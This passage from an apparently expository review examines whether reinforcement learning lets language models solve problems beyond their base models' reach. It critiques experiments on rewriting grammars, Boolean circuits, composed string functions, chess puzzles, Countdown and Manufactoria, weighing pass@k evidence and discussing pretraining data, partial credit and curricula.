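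In Wu and colleagues' counts, larger models lost a smaller share of the questions their base models could solve. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 7%, the two 7-billion-parameter models 2% to 3%, and the two 14-billion-parameter models about 1%. Size may matter, but the trend can't be attributed to size alone, because the models also differ in training recipe and starting point, and the larger ones got fewer samples. The stronger models also had little room to gain on these tests, though RL could still make them lose problems. The 14-billion-parameter base model behind AceReason, for example, solved all the AIME 2025 problems and 99.8% of MATH500 within 4,096 attempts.

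A further difficulty is that ProRL, Skywork and both AceReason models began from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The "base model" in these comparisons had therefore already learned from the outputs of a long RL run. If that run produced new abilities, they would count here as abilities the base model already had.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their products, so outsiders can't repeat the test on those models. DeepSeek published both R1-Zero and the model it started from, but drawing 8,192 samples of 10,000 tokens for each of 30 AIME problems would take about 2.5 billion tokens per model. For tasks in which a model works for hours with tools, almost no one could run thousands of attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, in which the model answers once and gets a score, and they suggest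 that training with repeated feedback from an environment might go further.

A model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of 3.7 in 10,000, so these tests can't rule out that the base model would have found a solution with more attempts. For a stronger test, experimenters need to control what the model learns in pretraining, so that they know which skills it had before RL began.

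## Experiments in which the pretraining data are known

When RL lets a model solve a problem that its base model never solved, the solution method may still have been in the pretraining data. Outsiders can't search the pretraining data of models such as Qwen2.5, so some researchers pretrain small models themselves, often on data that a program generates from fixed rules. If the program can't produce a certain kind of step, that step is absent from the data (sense 1). The researchers can use the same rules to check every step of a solution as well as its final answer.

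### A world of rewriting rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments. Their artificial world has an alphabet of 20 letters and a list of rules, each linking one letter to a string of two to six letters. An expansion replaces a letter with its string, and a contraction replaces the string with its letter. No two rules share a string, so each string can contract to only one letter.

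Suppose that one rule links c to ae and another links a to bc. The word bae then contracts to a in two steps. First ae becomes c, which leaves bc, and then bc becomes a. Each step is primitive because it applies one rule. A model could also write bae → a directly. This macro contraction gives a correct result but is not a rule of the grammar. If another rule links b to dff, the step dffae → bc is a parallel contraction, which carries out two independent contractions at once. The researchers call any other non-primitive step spurious, meaning that it breaks the rules.

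The model was a 12-layer transformer, pretrained from scratch on chains of 5 to 50 randomly chosen primitive steps. The program that generated the chains never merged two steps, so the data contained no macro or parallel contractions. The chains also had no goal, so they showed how words can change but not how to reach a particular letter.

In the RL stage, a program then picked a target letter and expanded it repeatedly into a long word, and the model had to contract the word back to the target within 256 tokens. At level 1, the shortest primitive solution fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps too long, and so on up to level 5. From level 2 onwards, the model can only succeed with a shortcut. The training problems came from levels 1 to 3, with 60% of them at level 1.

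A rollout earned a reward of 1 if its steps had the right format, each step started from the word that the previous one produced, and the last letter was the target. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar, so a model could have earned full reward by turning the whole word into the target in one step that broke the grammar's rules.

### New steps, and how far they reach

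The researchers tested the pretrained model on 80 new problems, 16 per level. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 14 (17.5%): ten at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After training with GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although RL had never included problems that hard.

This is strong evidence of a larger effective support (sense 4). The pretrained model failed all 32,768 attempts at the 32 hardest problems, so its average success rate on them was below about 0.0001, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would solve about 0.15% of such problems with 16 attempts at each.

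The shortcuts appeared late. At first, successful rollouts consisted mostly of primitive steps, which RL made more reliable. Macro contractions started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive ones by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions increased later. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it wrote were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it no longer depended on finding a new one by chance for each problem.

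The pretrained model already produced a few shortcuts, though. No primitive solution fits within the limit at levels 2 and 3, so each of its four successes there must have contained at least one shortcut, valid or spurious. RL could reinforce these. The training program also sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each position, so every token in a reinforced shortcut was already among the policy's top five when the model wrote it. The run therefore never left the exact support (sense 3) of the policy generating the rollouts at that moment. But thousands of updates changed which tokens were in the top five, so the policy could reach solutions that the pretrained model practically never produced.

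The result also depends heavily on the token limit. Every problem has a primitive solution by construction, so a model that knew only primitive steps could solve all of them with enough tokens. RL taught the model new steps that let it solve more problems, but only the token limit had kept it from solving those problems before.

### Why copying the successes was not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which samples rollouts from the current model and trains it to imitate the successful ones. Both methods used the same kinds of problems, the same reward and groups of four rollouts. RFT improved faster at first but levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, and the gap was largest on the hardest problems. Since RFT also updates the model online from its own scored outputs, online updating alone doesn't explain GRPO's success.

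RFT didn't lack experiments either. It produced many non-primitive steps, but most of them were spurious. When a successful rollout contains a spurious step, RFT trains the model to copy that step along with everything else. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, and that a certain kind of step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's push on that kind of step is proportional to

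$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

In a group with two successes and two failures, a valid macro that occurs in both successes and neither failure gets a push of $2 \times (1 - 0) = 2$. A spurious step that occurs in one success and both failures gets $2 \times (0.5 - 1) = -1$, so GRPO makes it less likely, while RFT would train on it once.

This doesn't prove that a model has to learn from failures. The paper also shows that RFT and the basic policy gradient point in the same direction when the updates are very small and the samples unlimited. They differ when groups are small and RFT repeatedly copies the same mistakes, so RFT might have done better with much larger groups.

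### What pretraining had to supply

Whether RL found shortcuts depended on how the pretraining data were arranged. The program that wrote the chains chose each step at random from those available, weighting each contraction by a factor $\rho$. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction was 1/4 at $\rho = 1$ and 4/7 at $\rho = 4$, the standard setting. A higher $\rho$ produced more contractions, and more of them in a row.

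Models pretrained with a low $\rho$ never reliably developed macros during RL. To find out why, the researchers made a dataset with about as many contractions as at $\rho = 2$, but fewer in a row. RL on a model pretrained on this dataset went about as badly as at $\rho = 1$, so the pretraining data needed consecutive contractions, not just many of them.

A likely reason is that a run of contractions puts both ends of a macro close together. When bae becomes bc and bc becomes a, the model only has to leave out the middle line to write the shortcut. The macro is new text, but it is close to what the model has read. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplied weak ingredients and RL built procedures from them. This is a fair description of what they found, although "built" here means compressing a sequence of known steps, and the experiment doesn't show a model acquiring a new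 primitive skill.

### Boolean circuits with an ordinary language model

In the grammar, a macro is a fixed string of letters, so a model could memorise rewarded strings one by one. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, which had to simplify Boolean circuits. A circuit is a list of gates that combine true and false values. For example, one gate might compute $B \oplus B$ and the next $A \oplus (B \oplus B)$, where $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. $B \oplus B is always false, so the circuit reduces to $A$. A primitive step removes one gate, and a macro removes several at once.

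Qwen3-4B's pretraining data certainly included Boolean logic, so the researchers gave the gates meaningless names. They taught the model what these names meant by supervised fine-tuning on examples that removed one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted the limit, but it rarely solved circuits with longer solutions, even with 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the GRPO model solved 27 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution was one line over the limit, 20 at two lines over, 6 at three and 4 at four. A program checked every step of these solutions with exact Boolean algebra and found no invalid steps.

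Variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model couldn't rely on memorised strings. The table shows how often it correctly used four shortcuts on test circuits where they applied. None of these shortcuts appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \land (Y \oplus \lnot Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
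| $X \lor (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \land Y) \lor X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

Here $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". In the first three shortcuts, the part in brackets is always true or always false, so the model can drop it. The model used the third shortcut even though training had never required it. The fourth works for a different reason, and the model never used it. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of strings, but limited to one family of simplifications.

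The comparison has a weakness that the grammar experiment doesn't, because its base model had just been fine-tuned to remove gates one at a time. That fine-tuning may have made shortcuts rare, even if the original Qwen3-4B would have taken them readily once given the gates' definitions. In that case, RL would have restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. This is difficult to test because the original model wasn't trained on the made-up gate names, though a prompt could explain them.

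### When reinforcement learning added nothing

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) also pretrained models from scratch but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their transformers had about 45 million parameters and learned two operations on short strings. Traversal replaces each symbol with a fixed partner, and shift moves the first symbol to the end. For example, traversal turns TSKE3 into 4EUOT, and a shift then gives EUOT4.

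Some models were pretrained only on double traversals and double shifts. They scored 0% on mixed tasks, which combined one traversal with one shift, and GRPO didn't help. When mixed tasks made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the models scored about 75% before RL, and GRPO added up to 10 percentage points. The researchers found the same pattern with longer procedures. Models pretrained on one and two traversals in a row scored 0% on three, before and after GRPO. When pretraining included some three-step examples, GRPO raised accuracy by 8 to 39 points, depending on the share of those examples. Models that could do the traversal task in one alphabet also failed completely in another, and a model with half a billion parameters did no better.

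In one exception, GRPO raised the score on a single traversal from 0% to about 6% for models pretrained only on two and three traversals. A single traversal is the first part of the longer tasks, so the models already had the skill and only had to learn to stop earlier.

Ni and colleagues connect these failures to the theorem that the ideal update under a KL penalty can't give any probability to an output that has zero probability under the base model. But the penalty was weak in most of their experiments, with a coefficient of 0.005. A more likely cause is that the rollouts contained no successes for GRPO to reinforce.

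Ni and colleagues' runs were also very short, at 60 GRPO steps, whereas macros in the rewriting grammar began to spread only after thousands of iterations. Each run used only familiar tasks or only unfamiliar ones, while Abdulsalam and colleagues mixed easy problems with hard ones, so that early successes could improve the steps needed later. Ni and colleagues also tested at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so a score of 0% doesn't show what the base model could do in a thousand attempts. The experiment shows that a short run can fail to join two skills that the model has practised separately, but a longer run with a better mix of problems might not fail.

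Other controlled studies also found that pretraining shapes what RL does. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Meterez and colleagues pretrained models on known mixtures of public datasets and then applied RL to mathematics questions. The outputs converged on one dominant style from the pretraining data, and models of different sizes could settle on different styles. This is clear evidence that RL amplifies patterns from pretraining, though mainly in how a model writes its answers. The study also found that RL on easier questions could improve results on harder ones.

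In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results. They built artificial reasoning problems from a small set of basic operations and varied how much of each kind a model saw at each stage of training. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. By this account, GRPO could do little for Ni and colleagues' models because the unfamiliar tasks were too far from what the models had learned, whereas a word one step over the token limit was close enough.

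### Reinforcement learning before pretraining is finished

Experiments in artificial worlds can prove that a step is missing from the pretraining data, but those data are far from ordinary text. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic model, but without such a proof. They pretrained a language model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of known text, about a fifth of it mathematics, and saved copies during pretraining. They then trained each copy with GRPO, either directly or after supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to the same problems.

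After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32. When RL followed fine-tuning, pass@1 rose further, but pass@32 fell slightly from the higher level that fine-tuning had reached. Bansal and colleagues conclude that direct RL expands what a model can do, and that the narrowing others have reported comes largely from the fine-tuning stage. They suspect that a model already trained on solutions to the questions mostly refines those solutions instead of exploring new ones.

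However, a higher pass@32 is weak evidence for expansion, because tests that stop at 32 attempts can't show whether RL made the base model's rare solutions more common or produced solutions that the base model practically never did. Fine-tuning before RL also can't be the whole cause of narrowing. Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs started directly from pretrained models, and the base models still overtook the RL versions at large numbers of attempts.

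The early results were also unstable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve test accuracy while others that differed only in random seed succeeded. In one pair of runs with nearly identical training rewards, one gained substantially on GSM8K, while the other barely improved with one attempt per problem and got worse with 32. An earlier project page for the study, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), says the researchers ran four seeds for these early copies and reported the best. The 18% figure therefore shows what RL can achieve at that stage, and a typical run may do worse.

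Direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems, where it did not match fine-tuning followed by RL. A model with four times as many parameters started from higher accuracy but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining helped much more, and direct RL then matched ordinary fine-tuning. The content of the pretraining data therefore mattered here, as it did in the rewriting grammar. Training with 64 rollouts per problem instead of 5 gave similar final results, even on problems that the starting model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts.

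Fine-tuning on written solutions could still outperform direct RL when the model saw many solutions to each problem. The dataset averages about 23 solutions per problem. A model fine-tuned on one solution per problem did no better than direct RL in 32 attempts once pretraining had passed 10 billion tokens, but a model fine-tuned on all of them did better. The variety of solutions came from outside the model, which is the theoretical advantage of supervised training.

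### The probability of every move

Pass@k only shows whether a model reached an answer. In chess, each position has a short list of legal moves, so researchers can also measure how likely the model was to choose each one before and after RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to a billion parameters on human games from Lichess. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A rollout earned a reward only if every move of the solution was right. No position in the test puzzles occurred in the training data, so the problems were new in sense 1, although each move was ordinary.

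To estimate a move's probability, the researchers sampled 128 written analyses of a position and averaged the probability the model gave the move after each. They did this for a 50-million-parameter model before RL and at several points during it. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, which the researchers call tail discovery. But it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already ranked first, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

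In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the right one was still unlikely. Over 750 steps of RL, the right move became the most likely, though another wrong move kept a considerable share.

These changes were more than a uniform sharpening of the model's preferences. Shen and colleagues raised all the pre-RL probabilities to a single power $\alpha$, chosen to best reproduce the post-RL probabilities. The best value after 750 steps was 1.35, so RL did sharpen the policy on average. But this adjustment removed only 17% of the difference between the two policies, and using a separate power for each position typically removed about half. RL had changed the order of the moves by probability, which no power above zero can do.

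Many of the "discovered" tail moves, however, may already have been within the model's effective support, at least as single moves. A move with a 4% probability counts as part of the tail, but a model has a 48% chance of choosing it at least once in 16 attempts. The puzzle results are consistent with this. RL raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Only the smallest of the four models in this comparison, with 20 million parameters, improved clearly on pass@16. RL improved performance on some hard puzzles but reinforced mistakes on others.

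Here too, the better a model predicted human games before RL, the higher its puzzle accuracy was afterwards, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 depending on the amount of RL. During RL, the models' written analyses came to include more alternatives and better moves, but the sequences of moves in them became hardly any longer. The analyses rarely contained full solutions that needed four moves in a row.

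### From small worlds to large models

In the rewriting grammar experiment, the model came to use valid steps that its training data did not contain. This one example is enough to refute the claim that RL can only repeat steps found in the training data, whatever the model's size. A failure in a small model would not prove that claim, because a longer run, another mix of problems or a larger network might have succeeded.

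These experiments don't show how often this happens in large models. A macro in the grammar is a short string, so a model can produce one by chance and be rewarded in the same rollout. A new method in mathematics may require dozens of unlikely choices before anything earns a reward. But large models start with far more skills, and a hard problem is more likely to have easier related problems that they can learn from.

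Large models have also seen far more combinations of skills. In Ni and colleagues' test, including a small share of mixed tasks in pretraining was enough for the models to solve most such tasks before any RL. Text from the web probably contains at least a few examples of most common combinations, so outside specialised work, a combination may rarely be missing entirely. RL is therefore more likely to have something to reinforce, but it is harder to show that its outputs are new.

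The rules of the artificial tasks also fix in advance which shortcuts are valid, so none of these experiments can produce a discovery in sense 5 (new to the world). The grammar study used a single set of rules and 16 problems per level, too few to estimate precisely how much RL helped. Its token limit rewards compression, whereas many reasoning models become more accurate during RL by writing longer answers. What the study shows about learning to skip steps may therefore not apply when a model has room to explore.

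When a model is pretrained on public text, researchers can search that text for a method as well as for an answer. Bansal and colleagues used such a model, and Shen and colleagues trained another on mathematical text to check their chess results. Both groups measured how often their models were right, but neither traced the methods behind the new successes back to the pretraining data.

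## Pretrained models on tasks they almost never solve

GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every rollout fails. Ordinary RLVR therefore provides the least signal on problems the model almost never solves, where a later success would be the best evidence that its effective support (sense 4) has grown.

To help models learn tasks they almost never solve, researchers have trained them on problems that combine skills they already have, given partial credit, started with easier problems, or supplied a few written solutions. Each of these methods adds something to the online updates, so a new ability may come as much from the addition as from the updates.

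### Joining functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models single functions that transform a string, then used RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another. Two functions from *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) illustrate this kind of problem. F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 58213 gives 82135 and then 12135. Applying G first gives 88213 and then 82138. A model that knows both functions still has to apply them in the right order and use the first function's output as the second's input.

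After RL, Yuan and colleagues' models could solve combinations of functions that the training had left out, including chains of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task on which the models had learned only the single steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results, which is good evidence that the RL updates, not the data alone, taught the models to compose. The combinations were new in sense 1, since the researchers controlled which ones the models saw, but the models already had every primitive skill before RL.

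*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), where each calculation uses the result of the one before. When the supervised examples included some chains of two calculations, RL substantially improved the model on chains of three to five. When they included no chains, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately.

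The two results may differ because one starting model occasionally completed a chain by chance and the other almost never did. A model can sometimes get a composition right even if it is missing from the training data.

Training on short chains of problems can also help with longer ones in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds new problems by making the answer to one problem an input to the next. The table shows average accuracy on three-problem chains for models trained by RL on single problems and for models whose RL training included two-problem chains.

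| Model size | Single problems | With two-problem chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Both columns show results after RL, so the difference between them comes from the choice of training problems. The models in the first column already solved many of the three-problem chains, so the comparison is better evidence about how to choose problems than about whether RL can reach solutions that were out of range.

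Practising skills separately seems to help much less than practising them together. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models often scored above 69% on the single skills they had practised with RL, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed two skills together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills was not always enough for composed tasks, although training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills.

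### The shape of a solution

The 1,013 puzzle is of a type called Countdown, which Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* to see which compositions a model learns first. They drew each solution as a tree in which every branching point is an arithmetic operation. The expression (a + b) × (c − d) gives a shallow, balanced tree because its two halves can be computed independently. The solution 7 × 11 × 13 + 12 gives a deep tree because each operation needs the result of the one before it.

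During RL, the models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones. They also learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and to produce tree shapes that were not in training. Trees with most of their depth on the right remained difficult, more so than other trees of the same depth. For example, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which makes 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, has this shape. One plausible reason is that a model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to the opening "8 ÷" before it has worked out what goes in the brackets.

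This training had no supervised stage, so the improvement came from RL and the choice of puzzles. The new shapes show that the models could rearrange what they had learned. But a shape missing from the RL puzzles may still be common in the base model's output, since pretraining text contains many arithmetic expressions of every shape. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how learning transfers than about effective support.

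### Combining remembered facts with new ones

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of composition in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They invented biographies of thousands of people and asked questions that combine facts the model had memorised with facts in the prompt. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor. The prompt might identify the editor, leaving the model to recall who the partner is and what they do. The hardest test questions involved at least one type of relation, such as "mentored by", that had never appeared in a training question.

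The researchers compared two ways of preparing a model for RL. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the two skills separately, with some questions answerable from memory and others from the prompt. The second was supervised fine-tuning on questions that combined both skills. In both cases, RL then used combined questions and rewarded only the final answer. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions.

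| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| Combined questions | 10.5% | 26.1% |
| Combined questions, then RL | 17.1% | 33.1% |
| Separate skills, then RL | 36.9% | 50.5% |

Comparing 36.9% with 10.5% overstates the effect of RL, because the model that scored 10.5% had no RL. With RL, it reached 17.1%. The Llama model that had learned the skills separately also answered about a fifth of the questions correctly before RL, so on average these were not questions it almost never solved. The Llama model trained on combined questions before RL did better on familiar sequences of relations, scoring 83.8% after RL, compared with 74.9% for the one that had learned the skills separately.

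Results with many attempts are better evidence about effective support. When the Qwen model had first learned the separate skills, the RL version stayed clearly ahead of its starting model at up to 512 attempts, but when it had first learned the combined questions, the starting model caught up within about 32. On questions the model failed both before and after RL, its first mistake moved from an average of 18.5% of the way through the required steps to 71.8%. That mistake usually concerned a fact in the prompt before RL and a fact the model had to remember afterwards. The model had evidently become better at using the prompt and moving on to the next fact.

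Supervised fine-tuning can also produce part of this ability. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen model on a mixture of both separate skills and combined questions, without RL. It scored 43.3% on the hardest questions, not far below the 50.9% reached by fine-tuning on the separate skills and then using RL. Fine-tuning on the separate skills and then on combined questions worked much worse, reaching less than half the accuracy of RL on the same questions. RL on the separate skills alone barely helped, raising accuracy from 24.1% to 27.9%. The gain therefore required training on combined questions, and RL on those questions worked better than most of the supervised alternatives.

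### Partial credit and a long wait

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of reinforcement learning raising a model's success rate from near zero. It adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end and send the robot to a destination that depends on the colour removed. The paper introduces a small programming language for these factories and new puzzles in 14 families. Programs in this language can't have been in the model's earlier training data, so correct ones are new in sense 1.

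Their main experiment used the HAS family of puzzles, in which the factory must accept a tape if it contains a given sequence of colours anywhere. The starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was below about 0.023%, at 95% confidence. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, so even at that upper bound, a success would occur only about once every six steps. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test.

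The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. With this partial credit, the model learned to write programs that handled more of the tapes, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

At that point, the researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, less than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period of training with little visible progress. However, some programs probably succeeded during those 450 steps. A success rate of only 0.1%, too low to show on a chart, would still have given GRPO about 350 successes to reinforce.

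Two sample programs show what the model learned. The puzzle was to accept any tape containing BRRR, a blue followed by three reds. The starting model's program rejected the tape at the first wrong colour, so it accepted only tapes that began with BRRR. The trained model's program went back to the right earlier stage. For example, when one blue followed another, it treated the second blue as a possible start of the sequence.

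RL expanded the model's effective support here, because the model failed 12,800 times before training and solved every puzzle afterwards. But its method is the standard way of searching for a string with a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input. Computer science textbooks explain this method, and the model described even its failed solution in those terms. RL taught the model to carry out a known idea correctly in an unfamiliar language.

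Nobody gave the model a correct program, so the solutions came from its own rollouts. The tests did provide extra information by indicating how close each program was to working. Training on easier puzzles first could replace this partial credit, but only when those puzzles called for similar methods. The model mastered HAS after training on three basic families and then on REGEX, in which the whole tape must match a pattern. It didn't master HAS when REGEX was replaced with COMPR, which is about as difficult but involves reading the colours as binary digits and checking whether the number is large enough.

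Partial credit failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put a given sequence at the front of the tape. A factory can add colours only at the end, so the program has to rearrange the tape. For a red and blue tape, one solution is to add a green marker and the new sequence at the end, then move the original colours behind them one by one until the marker reaches the front. The model's programs passed somewhat more tests as training went on, but none passed them all.

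Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the wait on HAS. Reusing successful rollouts from earlier steps made the rise come earlier, but the model then took longer to reach full accuracy. Adding the failed tests to the model's context for another try also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable. The same long wait and sudden rise occurred with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS and with the Qwen model on REGEX. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles.

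### Which abilities carry over

Sun and colleagues tested how far such learning extends by training the Qwen model to write programs that predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The 6,000 training problems came from six families, with variations such as a spinning ball or a rotating container. The starting model could already solve some of the basic problems, so an all-or-nothing reward was enough. The success rate during training jumped to about 70% near step 200.

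The trained model solved 70–85% of new basic-level problems, depending on the family. With smaller containers and faster balls, its success rate fell to 50–75% at the next level, 15–50% at the one after, and single digits at the hard level. It did well on combinations that were left out of training. For example, it solved 60–70% of the problems in which the container both rotated and moved, compared with almost none before RL.

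This contrasts with the failures in *OMEGA*. The researchers suggest that programs are easier to combine than mathematical arguments, because a programmer can often join two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new step. The combinations weren't in the RL problems, but they may have been in the pretraining data, since code for bouncing balls is common online. The Manufactoria programs are much more likely to have been absent from pretraining.

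The model still scored near zero on paths constructed to repeat exactly, which the researchers take as a sign that it can't find qualitatively new strategies. But a correct simulator would predict a repeating path like any other, so the failures may instead come from errors in the programs that ordinary test problems did not expose.

### A curriculum with written solutions

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) train models on competition mathematics in three rounds. In each round, they first sample 256 solutions per training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those solutions. They then run GRPO on hard problems that the model still sometimes solves. Over the three rounds,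 each model trains on a total of 60 to 103 written solutions.

The researchers applied this method to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Averaged over models and tests, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each problem once per model, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts each. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

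These figures need some caution because some of them conflict. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model's reported pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86. Excluding that model, curriculum training led to solutions for 173 of 452 previously unsolved problems and the loss of 33 previously solved ones, which is still a clear improvement. The single-attempt scores are also inconsistent. One table gives the curriculum version of Qwen2.5-7B 63.9% on MATH500 at one attempt, while another gives it 46.1% at one attempt and 63.9% at two.

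Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled for long mathematical reasoning, solved only 5 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, far below the results DeepSeek published for it. Perhaps the test cut its answers short or could not parse their format. The teacher's solutions all ended with the answer in a standard box, so the fine-tuning could have raised some scores just by teaching the models to finish with a boxed answer.

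The improvement can't be credited to RL alone, because the method combines written solutions, problem selection and GRPO. The researchers compared it with ordinary RLVR but not with fine-tuning on the same solutions without RL. A few dozen examples are far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, but they add outside information exactly where the model's own rollouts fail. The test of effective support is also fairly weak, because a problem that a model fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of 1.2%, high enough for an ordinary RL run to find solutions.

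### When knowing every step isn't enough

Qu tested the effect of supervision more directly with the functions F and G. Each problem used both functions and required two to four operations. The model had to get every intermediate string right. Before RL, Qu gave copies of three small models different supervised training. Some copies learned only F, while others learned both functions separately. Qu then trained some copies from each group on 100 or 300 examples that combined F and G. Every copy then received the same 150 GRPO updates. The table gives the share of 150 new problems solved in one attempt before and after RL. The results after RL are averages over three runs.

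| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

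The models that had learned both functions applied each almost perfectly when asked for just one, so applying one after the other would have solved nearly every problem. Yet none of them produced a complete solution in 9,600 attempts, and RL didn't help the two Qwen models at all. Supervised training on a hundred examples of combinations was enough to change this. For Qwen3-1.7B, it raised success at one attempt from zero to 6.4%, and RL then raised it to 45.2%.

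RL also increased the share of problems that models solved within 64 attempts, from 18.0% to 48.2% for that copy of Qwen3-1.7B. This expands effective support, but only at 64 attempts, and has no bearing on exact support (sense 3).

Gemma seems to be an exception, because it improved after learning only the separate functions. The training logs show that before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those 6 only once, its success rate was about 0.005%, and a model with that rate would have a 64% chance of failing all 9,600 attempts on the new problems. These few successes were enough for RL to start from, even though Gemma had solved none of the new problems in the earlier test.

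The models may have failed to combine F and G partly because of how Qu prepared them. Training a small model only on single operations may teach it to stop after one, and a model that has never seen a worked chain of operations may not know how to write the intermediate strings in the format the checker requires. If so, the examples of combinations taught the models this format as well as how to combine operations. The Boolean-circuit experiment with Qwen3-4B had a similar weakness.

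### Three starting points

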